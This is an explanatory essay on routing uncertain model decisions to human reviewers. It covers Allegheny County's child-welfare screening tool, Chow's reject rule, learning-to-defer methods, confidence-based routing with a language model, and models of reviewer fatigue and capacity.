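# Routing borderline cases to human reviewers and how those reviewers behave

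## What routing by uncertainty is and what it assumes about people

Routing by uncertainty divides decisions between a statistical model and people. The model scores every case, and the organisation accepts its answer unless the score is unclear, in which case a person decides. Versions of this approach are used in medical screening, welfare administration and content moderation. Human review is slow and expensive, so it seems sensible to reserve it for the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. Designers can usually measure the model fairly well, but they tend to know much less about the reviewers, and the value of the scheme depends heavily on them.

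### A report of neglect in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of child maltreatment since August 2016. Suppose a teacher reports that a nine-year-old girl keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes, and that she has a younger brother. State staff classify the report as neglect. The county must investigate reports that meet the legal definition of abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate neglect. It can screen the report in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes the report without one.

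Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe what happens next in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. A call screener reviews the allegation, looks up the family in the county's linked records and runs the model. The model uses those records to predict whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It gives each child in the household a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

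If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score. The report then defaults to an investigation, and a supervisor must explicitly approve screening it out. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a low-risk notice recommends screening the report out, but the screener can screen it in without special approval. The score of 14 falls between these thresholds, so the screener sees the score and no recommendation. Because of the girl's age, her report would not have been in the low-risk group even if both children had scored 3.

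Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, put 72% of referrals between the high-risk group (24%) and the low-risk group (4%). Allegheny County has since moved the lower threshold. By April 2024, according to its Department of Human Services, the low-risk notice covered scores of 1 to 12 in households where every child was at least seven.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the desk had 15,768 referrals in 2017, or about 43 a day. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. Between 4 and 15 screeners are on duty, depending on the day and hour.

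### Scores, thresholds and deferral

A score is the number a model gives a case, and a threshold is a score at which the treatment of the case changes. The uncertainty band is the range of scores for which a person decides the case instead of the model. Handing a case to a person is called "deferral" when described as the model's action and "routing" when described as the organisation's.

Deferral differs slightly from abstention, in which a model declines to answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes deferral by its fallback decision-maker, usually a human expert, whose performance the designer models. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant penalty. The designer then assigns the same penalty to every handover, however well or badly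 the expert handles that kind of case.

A model is calibrated if its scores match outcomes, so that about 30% of cases scored 30% turn out positive. Without calibration, the band of scores sent to reviewers can be in the wrong place. If 20% of the cases scored 5% turn out positive, the model will decide many cases that a person should have reviewed. Allegheny's 1-to-20 score is a ranking, not a probability. Each point holds 5% of the referred children, ordered by predicted risk, so a 20 means a child is in the top 5%. The score doesn't show how many of those children are later removed from home, which has to be looked up separately.

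### Three arrangements that people confuse

Allegheny is actually an imperfect example of routing, because no neglect report there opens or closes without a person. It helps to keep three arrangements apart:

- Routing: the person decides only the cases in the band, and the model decides the rest.
- Score in view: the person decides every case, with the model's output as one more piece of information.
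- Approval: the machine proposes a decision and the person accepts or rejects it.

A survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), *AI, Meet Human*, distinguishes routing from approval. In routing, an extra step assigns each case to either the machine or a person, who then decides it alone. In approval, the person reviews the case already knowing what the machine concluded. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) uses "AI-assisted decision-making" to mean that a person sees the machine's score and makes every final decision. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an intermediate form, in which the system decides most cases by itself while people monitor it and step in when it reports an anomaly. This is close to routing, except that cases go to a person because of an anomaly report rather than a score in the uncertain range.

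In Allegheny, people decide with the score in view for the 72% of cases in the middle, and their role is close to approval at the two ends. A benefit office could use a purer version of routing. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a hypothetical eligibility system that settles ordinary claims but hands over to an official when, for example, a claimant's income records conflict with the income declared. The EDPS also warns that approval can weaken until people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. The decision is then in effect automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

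The distinction matters for reading the evidence, because most research on caseworkers is about showing them a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 maltreatment reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where only some teams could see a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in a randomised evaluation that gave supervisors a score alongside the usual records. In neither study did a model decide the easy cases by itself.

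This work therefore bears on routing only indirectly. Someone who sees every referral sees plain cases among the hard ones, which probably helps them remember what a plain case looks like, whereas a reviewer under routing sees only the borderline cases. The findings that should carry over are those about how good people's judgement is, whether they resist a number they think is wrong, and what they do when busy.

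### The middle of the scale is not the borderline

A score of 10 out of 20 usually doesn't mean a 50% chance of the outcome. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues report, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years, and children with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance. A child who scores 10 is near the middle of the ranking, but their risk of removal is probably not far above 5%.

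A score also doesn't mean the same thing in every county. When researchers applied the first Allegheny model to past referrals, about half of the highest-scored children the county had investigated had gone into foster care within two years, compared with 1% for the lowest-risk referrals.

A borderline case is one whose score lies close to the point at which the right decision changes, and that point depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an agency thought missing a child who would need removal was nine times as bad as a needless investigation, it would be indifferent between investigating and not investigating at a risk of 10%, so its borderline cases would be those near 10%. If it thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and no score in Douglas County would justify an investigation. (A real agency has other reasons to investigate, since removal is a narrow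 proxy for harm.) A review band centred on the midpoint of a 1-to-20 scale could therefore miss the borderline cases altogether and send reviewers mostly families whom almost any sensible rule would leave alone. Douglas County's caseworkers tended to disregard mid-range scores, which may have been a reasonable response.

Routing by score band can also miss cases that are uncertain because they are unusual. A family with a full record and very unusual circumstances can still get a low score, and under routing that report would close without anyone reading it. Allegheny deferred some cases to screeners in a fairly strict sense, but missing data triggered the deferral. In April 2017, about 10% of its incoming referrals got no score because the county held no more than basic demographic details on anyone involved, and screeners handled them as they had before scoring began. The EDPS lists the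 belief that systems will hand over atypical cases among several flawed assumptions about oversight. Systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, and even one that detects high uncertainty needs an explicit mechanism for passing the case on.

### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Political scientists had described the reviewer's position long before anyone automated part of the work. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Michael Lipsky (1969) wrote about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, public employees who deal with citizens all day, have considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. They have discretion, the room that rules leave to decide a case on its particulars, but they also have more cases than time. Big-city judges who get through tens of thousands of cases a year cannot form a full picture of each, and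 an officer breaking up a bar fight may arrest both men because there is no time to find out who started it. People in these jobs cope, sometimes deliberately and sometimes not, by simplifying what they see and settling into routines. In his later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky argues that the cumulative effect of these routines can turn a policy away from its intended direction.

Lipsky was writing about face-to-face work, often done under physical threat. Content moderators and radiologists reading files face neither condition, but they are also short of time. A routed case joins a queue, and the reviewer who picks it up already has ways of working through that queue.

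### What has to be true for routing to help

Routing must reduce errors if four things hold. Most research on reviewers amounts to a test of one or two of them.

1. The reviewer is more accurate than the model on the routed cases.
2. The reviewer decides independently of the model.
3. The reviewer has time to examine each case.
4. The reviewer follows the procedure.

Routing improves accuracy only if reviewers outperform the model inside the band. If a model would get 60% of 200 routed cases right, a reviewer who gets 70% right removes 20 errors, and one who gets 55% right adds 10. People don't necessarily do well where the model does badly, because a case can be hard for everyone. The reviewer needs something the model lacks, such as what the caller said on the phone. Allegheny's record of unaided judgement is discouraging, since before the tool arrived, the county screened in 48% of the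 lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have flagged. But those are mistakes by the model's own ranking, and they lie at the two ends of the scale, where routing wouldn't ask people to decide.

Independence can fail because of automation bias, which is following a machine's output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. If the 70% reviewer copies the machine on half of the 200 cases, the gain drops from 20 errors to 10. Hiding the machine's answer should prevent copying, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from shared information. In Allegheny, the overlap in information is large because the model uses only records that the screener can also open, though the screener may not have time to read them closely. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect this kind of overlap and so count the same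 facts twice, once from their own reading and once from the machine's advice. In the paper's model, when the overlap is high, the best arrangement is either the person alone or the machine alone, not the person with advice. This is a theoretical result about people who see the machine's score, but it suggests that in routing, too, a reviewer working from the same file as the machine adds less than an independent second opinion would.

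Routing assumes that reviewers have enough time, and it might itself give them more. Allegheny does not let its model settle the 28% of referrals at the ends of the score range. If it did, the same staff would have about 39% more time for each of the others, assuming all referrals take equally long. They probably don't, and an organisation could also cut staff instead. In an extreme case cited by the EDPS, social media moderators have seconds to judge each flagged item.

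The first version of the Allegheny tool marked its highest scores as "mandatory" screen-ins, but the county investigated 61% of them. The rules allowed supervisors to override the tool, so this was discretion, not rule-bending (informally departing from the prescribed procedure, for example by adjusting an input to get the desired score). Still, anyone who had planned for every "mandatory" case to be investigated would have been badly wrong. Organisations can also undermine their own review procedures. Poland's employment service let advisers override a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income data, many of the staff responsible for checking the notices passed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded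 volume.

The four assumptions are likely to fail together. A reviewer with two minutes per file has good reason to accept the machine's suggestion, and an accuracy figure that the designer measured on rested volunteers with no queue won't apply to that reviewer.

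## When deferring to a reviewer of fixed skill reduces errors

The mathematics of deferral starts with an idealised reviewer, whose known error rate doesn't change with the number of cases or with what the model has concluded about them. No real reviewer is like this, but the assumption lets one work out exactly which cases should go to a person and how accurate that person must be for deferral to be worthwhile.

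### Chow's rule and the width of the band

The oldest version of the problem comes from machines that read printed characters, which can reject a character too worn or smudged to identify reliably instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to each possible result and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. Alternatively, the designer fixes how many characters the machine may reject and minimises the errors. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and the rule now named after him is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer is too low.

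For a yes-or-no decision, a few lines of algebra give the uncertainty band. Suppose an agency is deciding whether to investigate a report, and let p be the probability of the outcome it wants to prevent. A needless investigation (a false positive) costs a, and a missed case (a false negative) costs b. Sending the report to a person costs k on average, which includes the person's time and the expected cost of their mistakes. The expected costs are then:

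- The model opens an investigation: (1 − p)a
- The model closes the report: pb
- A person decides: k

Deferring to the person is the best option when k is less than both pb and (1 − p)a. The first condition holds when p is above k/b, and the second when p is below 1 − k/a, so the band runs between these two values.

The band can also be empty, because its lower edge lies below its upper edge only if k/a + k/b < 1, or equivalently k < ab/(a + b). That limit is the model's expected loss at p = a/(a + b), where the model is least useful because opening and closing the report have the same expected loss. If a person's k is above the limit, they should get no cases.

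In the earlier example, an agency thinks a missed child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, so a = 1 and b = 9. If a human decision carries a loss of 0.45, the band of cases sent to people runs from 5% to 55% risk, and most of it lies above the 10% at which the model alone would start to investigate. In Douglas County, where even the highest-scored children had a 35% chance of removal, an agency with these values would never let the model open an investigation by itself. It would close reports below 5% automatically and give the rest to people. If the loss from a human decision were 0.8, the band would shrink to between about 9% and 20%, and at 0.9 it would disappear.

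When both kinds of mistake cost 1, the band is symmetrical and runs from k to 1 − k. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, for which the band runs from 20% to 80%. The decision is the same for any p above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. The scores therefore only need to be calibrated well enough to put each case on the correct side of each edge. If they aren't, Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make the rule's tradeoff between errors and rejections suboptimal, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

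Treating k as a single number is also a simplification, because reviewers make both kinds of mistake and the mix depends on the case. Suppose the reviewers in the nine-to-one agency miss 10% of the real cases and wrongly investigate 20% of the others, and their time costs 0.1 per report. Then k is 0.1 + 0.1pb + 0.2(1 − p)a, which rises with p because misses are weighted so heavily. The same comparison now gives a band from about 4% to 41%. To set its band this way, an agency would need to measure its reviewers' two error rates separately.

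### Coverage and error

It is hard to put a cost on a human decision, and much work avoids doing so. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the trade-off between how many cases a model answers and how accurate it is on them. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One gives an answer to every case, and the other outputs 1 if the system should use that answer and 0 if it should say "I don't know". Coverage is the share of cases that get a 1. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases. If the loss counts mistakes, selective risk is the error rate among the answers the system gives.

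If the model's confidence ranks cases well, reducing coverage reduces the error rate, because the cases removed are those the model would most often get wrong. Engineers usually plot the error rate against coverage in what *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls an error-reject curve. An organisation can then set a maximum error rate and find the highest coverage that satisfies it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. It requires no information about reviewers, but its error rate excludes every case they decide.

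The selective error rate can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 cases fall in the uncertainty band. The model is wrong on 35% of those (700 errors) and 5% of the other 8,000 (400 errors). On its own it makes 1,100 errors, a rate of 11%. If it stops answering in the band, its coverage is 80% and its selective error rate is 5%, so errors seem to have fallen by more than half.

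But somebody still has to decide the 2,000 cases. If reviewers are wrong on 25% of them, they make 500 errors, and the whole system makes 900. Routing has avoided 200 errors, and the overall rate has gone from 11% to 9%. With other levels of reviewer error, the same arithmetic gives:

| Reviewer error in the band | Errors by reviewers | Errors in the whole system | Change from the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
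| 15% | 300 | 700 | 400 fewer |
| 25% | 500 | 900 | 200 fewer |
| 35% | 700 | 1,100 | None |
| 45% | 900 | 1,300 | 200 more |

If reviewers' time didn't matter, they would be worth using whenever their error rate was below 35%, the model's own error rate in the band. With a reviewer error rate of 25%, it takes ten reviews to avoid one error, which would be five to ten hours of work at the 30 to 60 minutes a typical referral takes in Allegheny County. If the organisation considers one error as bad as having to do 20 reviews, then 2,000 reviews must avoid more than 100 errors to be worthwhile, so the reviewers' error rate must be below 30%.

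Deferral can also reduce errors across the whole band while adding them near its edges. If both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewer time is free and the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time, Chow's rule gives a band from 25% to 75%. Suppose the organisation has set it from 20% to 80%. For a case scored 22%, a calibrated model that answers "no" is wrong 22% of the time and the reviewer 25% of the time, so sending such cases to the reviewer adds errors.

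### Cases that are hard for everyone

The worked example, like Chow's rule with a constant k, treats every case as equally difficult for the reviewer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption and calls the result learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows some other condition especially well, the model should defer even when it is fairly confident.

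Madras and colleagues therefore score the model and the reviewer together. For each case, the system's loss is the model's loss if the model decides and the reviewer's loss if the reviewer decides. In the notation of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, h(x) is the model's answer to case x, m is the reviewer's answer, y is the right one, and r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. When all mistakes count equally, the system loss is:

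L(h, r) = the share of cases where r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y, plus the share where r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y

In the worked example this is 4% plus 5%, or 9%. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to Chow's with a constant k.

Mozannar and Sontag derive the rule that minimises this loss. The model should defer when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the reviewer's, given all the information the model has about the case. If the reviewer has also talked to the family, the model can apply this rule without a record of the conversation, as long as it has an estimate of how often reviewers are right on cases that look like this one. The comparison can also include reviewers' time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) applies one penalty when the expert is wrong and a further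 fixed penalty for every consultation, so the model keeps the case when the expert is only slightly more likely to be right.

Suppose the 2,000 cases in the band are of two kinds, with 1,000 of each, and the model is wrong on 35% of both. Reviewers are wrong on 10% of the first kind, perhaps because the caller's account usually settles the question, and on 40% of the second. Their average error rate is still 25%, and sending them the whole band still avoids 200 errors. Sending them only the first kind avoids 250, with half as many reviews. Adjusting the width of the band can't achieve this, because the model can be equally uncertain about both kinds. To separate them, the organisation needs to know something about each case besides its score.

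Whether a reviewer can help depends partly on why the model is uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case can be ambiguous because the model is too simple to capture the real pattern, or because the facts it uses don't determine the answer. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. A reviewer may help with both, by seeing a pattern the model can't represent or by knowing a fact it doesn't have. But some uncertainty is about the future. Whether a court will remove a child within two years depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, and a reviewer can't predict those any better than the model can.

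Reviewers might be quite good at novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data, because people can reason about circumstances they haven't met before. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter to catch the novel cases that a score band misses. It compares each new case with the training data before the model makes a prediction. Such a filter is easy to add to an existing model, but it can't detect ambiguity because it doesn't use the model's output. An organisation that wants reviewers to see both novel and ambiguous cases probably needs both the filter and the score band.

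People can also define for themselves where a model can be trusted. In an experiment on content moderation, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* had 240 crowdworkers write keyword rules to select the comments on which a toxicity model could be relied on. The comments the model flagged within those selections were more often toxic than those it flagged when working alone. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, combining it with the rules worked better than using either alone. When it had been trained on comments from elsewhere, the combination did better than the model alone but not the rules alone. The crowdworkers used information they could see in the text that a confidence score leaves out.

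### Training a model to defer

Stating the optimal rule is much easier than training a model to follow it. Most models learn by making small adjustments that reduce a loss. The error count works poorly as that loss because a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged, until a case flips from wrong to right and the count jumps. Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the error count. The model with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest errors. A surrogate is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule.

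Mozannar and Sontag construct a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as an extra answer. On each training case, the loss falls as the model puts more weight on the right answer. If the reviewer got that case right, the loss also falls as the model puts more weight on "defer". Suppose that, for one type of case, the answer is "yes" 65% of the time and reviewers are right 75% of the time. The ideal model weights "yes", "no" and "defer" in the proportions 65 to 35 to 75, or about 37%, 20% and 43%. Because "defer" has the largest weight, the case goes to a person, as the optimal rule requires.

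A simpler approach would be to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when reviewers are right, and send each case to the classifier or a reviewer, whichever is more likely to be correct. This works in principle, but Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail when the classifier isn't very flexible. In their example there are two groups of cases, reviewers are perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. If the classifier is trained on all the cases, the line is a compromise between the groups and is likely to do badly on both. Training it jointly with the deferral rule avoids this, because the larger group can be left to the reviewers and the line fitted properly to the smaller one.

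The combined system gets better, but the model gets worse on its own, so an organisation that loses half its reviewers can't simply let the model take over their cases. The same specialisation appears when a person decides what to delegate to a machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent that books flights, whose users never trust it with business trips. Its designer can improve the combined result by retraining it for personal travel only, even if it gets worse at business bookings. They prove that there is no limit to how much better the best teammate can be than the best standalone agent. They also show that finding the best teammate is computationally hard in general, because the person and the machine see different facts and the designer has to choose which combinations of circumstances the machine should handle well.

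### Tests on stored and simulated people

The evidence that learning to defer works comes largely from computer experiments in which no person receives a routed case. Madras and colleagues had difficulty getting data on real decisions, so they used real records and simulated the decision-maker with a second neural network. One set of records, COMPAS, covers criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The simulated decision-maker also received data on whether each defendant had reoffended violently. It was wrong on 24% of cases and the ordinary model on 29%. But the extra data revealed the answer for every violent reoffender, and no judge or official would have it at the time of the decision. The experiment shows that a deferring model can make use of a partner with better information, but not that real partners have better information.

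In another version, the researchers made the simulated decision-maker inconsistent by giving each of its predictions about defendants younger than average a 30% chance of being reversed. This made it less accurate overall than the model. Even so, the deferring model learned to hand over more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either alone. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result, because it shows that a reviewer who is worse on average can still be worth consulting. That depends on the reviewer's weakness being large, stable and tied to information available to the model, and here the researchers had built in this weakness themselves.

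Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for chest X-rays and for some of their image tests. They also used CIFAR10H, which contains labels that real people gave to small photographs of animals and vehicles, among other things. With stored labels, the model defers by looking up a person's earlier answer. This is a better test than a simulation because the mistakes are human. But the person who gave the label wasn't working through difficult cases that the model had selected, and a stored answer can't get worse as the day goes on or change because the reviewer knows that the model declined to decide.

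Training also requires a record of reviewers' decisions on a broad range of cases, including those the model will later decide alone. An office that has just started routing will have this record from earlier years. But its new human decisions will come only from the band, so it will gradually lose the ability to check whether reviewers have become better or worse at other cases, unless it also sends them some ordinary ones.

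### Routing by confidence between a language model and lay reviewers

Collecting new answers from people is a harder test of the method. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence score each time. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions, three to five per question, and rated their own confidence. The researchers left out one source on which the model was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence scores and choose routing thresholds, and tested the routing on the other 952.

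The model alone got 68.9% of these right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

One reason is that the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router could have added only about nine percentage points. The other is that the model's confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers, which made it a poor guide to where those questions were. On the deception questions, where people were most useful, it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did slightly better than the model on one of the three deception sets (83.3% against 81.7%), and they detected social manipulation while the model detected technical threats.

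Xu and colleagues also examined the 122 test questions on which the model was least confident, which are the ones an ordinary uncertainty band would send to people. The model got 37.7% of them right and people got 28.4%, so sending them all to people would have meant about 11 fewer correct answers. A perfect router would have reached 53.3%, because people correctly answered some questions that the model got wrong. Rules that took both sides' confidence into account achieved some of this gain. They beat both the model and the people when the researchers analysed participants individually, but the result wasn't statistically significant for majority votes.

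Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy on the same questions to 38.3%, slightly above the model's. But the improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's own answer was correct and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

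This result doesn't show that routing by confidence fails in general, because the participants were members of the public, some of the questions were written for people with doctorates, and the model was 19 points more accurate on average. A caseworker who has spoken to the family is much better placed relative to the model than someone reading the same exam question. The study does undermine the idea that low confidence alone is a reason to ask a person. It also suggests that ordinary reviewers will usually add less as models get stronger, unless the reviewers have information the models don't.

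### Guarantees for answers released without review

Since confidence scores can be this unreliable, some researchers look for guarantees that don't require the scores to be right. *Classification with Reject Option* uses conformal prediction, a technique that calibrates a model on cases with known answers, to guarantee error rates without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply a similar idea to AI systems that check their own work. In these systems one model writes an answer, another scores it and gives feedback, and the first revises the answer until the score reaches a threshold or the attempts run out. Answers that pass go out unread, and the other tasks go to human experts. The organisation has to choose the threshold and the number of attempts, and Cho and Sun's procedure for choosing them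 is as follows:

1. Run the system on pilot tasks, picking a threshold at random for each one, and have an expert mark the first answer that passes.
2. For each combination of threshold and attempt limit, count the errors among the answers it would have released. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit.
3. Approve the combinations for which this is very unlikely, with a correction for testing several at once.
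4. Use the approved combination that releases the most answers. If there is none, send every task to an expert.

With a limit of 5%, three possible thresholds and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad rule, 88 released answers with no errors would be enough to approve a rule that uses all the attempts. In practice, approval takes many more evaluations, because the marked answers are spread over all the thresholds and most of them provide no evidence about the strictest one.

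Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. After ten rounds of revision, 11.35% of the answers were still wrong, too many for the organisation to release them all. The procedure released an average of 2.50% of answers with 1,000 expert evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The averages are slightly misleading because the outcome was nearly all or nothing. With 1,000 evaluations, the procedure approved a rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29 of 30. That rule releases an answer only if it gets the maximum score within ten attempts, which happened for a quarter of the questions.

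For comparison, releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 would have automated 76.9% of the questions, but with an error rate of 5.72%. An organisation using this rule would have exceeded its own error limit without knowing it.

The evaluations take a lot of expert time. If marking an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, the time spent on 5,000 evaluations is recovered only after about 20,000 further tasks, of which the system handles a quarter. The number of evaluations required also rises steeply as the system's error rate approaches the limit. In simulations with a limit of 10%, it took 600 evaluations to be fairly sure of approving a useful rule when the true error rate was five points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. Cho and Sun prove that no procedure can avoid this growth, however it chooses which answers to check. The guarantee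 also depends on the system staying the same after the pilot and on later tasks resembling the pilot tasks, so an organisation that upgrades its model has to repeat the evaluations.

This experiment again used a substitute for human experts. The "expert" judgements came from the benchmark's answer key and a grading program, which the researchers corrected with the help of an AI tool and by checking the original reports. Real experts marking thousands of answers would miss some errors, and the guarantee covers only the errors they catch. It also covers only the answers that the system releases. With the strictest rule, three-quarters of the questions still go to people, including most of the ones the system got wrong. If people answered 10% of the questions sent to them incorrectly, the organisation's overall error rate would be about 8%, even though the answers released by the system were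 well within the 5% limit.

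## Deferral models in which reviewers tire, queues fill and skill drifts

An organisation can consider each case separately when deciding whether to send it to a reviewer whose accuracy is fixed. But if accuracy depends on workload, sending a reviewer one case also affects how accurately they decide the others.

Suppose again that 2,000 of 10,000 cases fall in the uncertainty band and reviewers get 25% of them wrong. The model makes 400 errors on the other 8,000. Of these errors, 280 are in the 1,000 cases just outside the band, where the model is wrong 28% of the time. Widening the band to include those 1,000 looks worthwhile, since reviewers are wrong only 25% of the time. But the same people now have half as many cases again. If the extra load raises their error rate to 28% on everything, the wider band makes things worse:

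| Cases sent to reviewers | Reviewer error rate | Reviewer errors | Model errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| 3,000, accuracy unchanged | 25% | 750 | 120 | 870 |
| 3,000, accuracy falls with load | 28% | 840 | 120 | 960 |

On the extra 1,000 cases, the tired reviewers make as many errors as the model would, so the 60 additional errors all come from the original 2,000. A one-point rise in the reviewers' error rate, to 26%, would have been enough to cancel the gain.

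More generally, if e(n) is the reviewers' error rate when they have n cases, they make n × e(n) errors in total. One more case adds about e(n) + n × e′(n) errors, where e′(n) is the rise in the error rate per extra case. In this example, if the error rate rises steadily, the second term is 6 percentage points at n = 2,000, so the band should stop where the model is wrong 31% of the time, not 25%. Because that edge moves with the workload, a fixed band will be too wide on some days and too narrow on others.

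### FALCON and the tiring reviewer

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system named FALCON to take this effect into account. They assume that a reviewer's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases the reviewer has already decided in the session. It rises during a short warm-up and then declines:

- Warm-up, until n reaches n₁: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)²
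- Fatigue, after n₁: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

The decline is steepest at n₂, and k sets how sudden it is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 200 images, a reviewer on this curve peaks after 10 cases and is still 98% accurate after 50, but drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. Only cases sent to the reviewer count towards n. An easy case is as tiring as a hard one, and the reviewer doesn't recover until the next session.

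FALCON treats routing as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. It works as follows:

1. The system looks at the current image and at n.
2. It gives the image to the model or to the reviewer.
3. It earns one point if the answer is right.
4. If the reviewer decided, n goes up by one.

The system aims to earn the most points over the whole session, so it may leave an early image to the model to keep the reviewer fresh for a harder one later. The reviewer's share of the images must stay between a lower and an upper limit. During training, a penalty on deferring grows whenever the share is above the upper limit, and a penalty on not deferring grows whenever it is below the lower one. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the model decides about 40% of the images. The lower limit can force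 the system to use a reviewer who has become worse than the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, and compared it with four deferral methods that ignore workload. They averaged accuracy over all the ways of dividing the images between model and reviewer. FALCON scored 74.0 on the everyday objects, against 71.0 for the best other method. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

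FALCON's lead depended heavily on how quickly the reviewers tired. When the researchers trained every method on one fatigue pattern at a time, FALCON led by 5.0 points with reviewers who tired rapidly, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 0.8 with reviewers who stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. With those steady reviewers, dividing the work between model and reviewer was no better than leaving it all to one of them.

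The fatigued humans in these experiments are simulated. A program looks up the accuracy for the current n and gives a random wrong answer at the corresponding rate, whatever the image shows. In one test the researchers replaced their own curve with one from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. FALCON still did best, though the answers were again simulated. The results show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, a system that counts their cases can do better than one that doesn't. The experiments didn't test how much real reviewers tire or whether a count of cases is a good measure of their fatigue.

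### Reviewers with a fixed share of the work

A limit on reviewers' time changes the best routing rule even if they never tire. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, assume that each person or model must handle a set share of cases in the long run, such as 10% for a human expert and 90% for a model. They prove that the expert should get the 10% of cases where the expert's advantage in accuracy over the model is largest.

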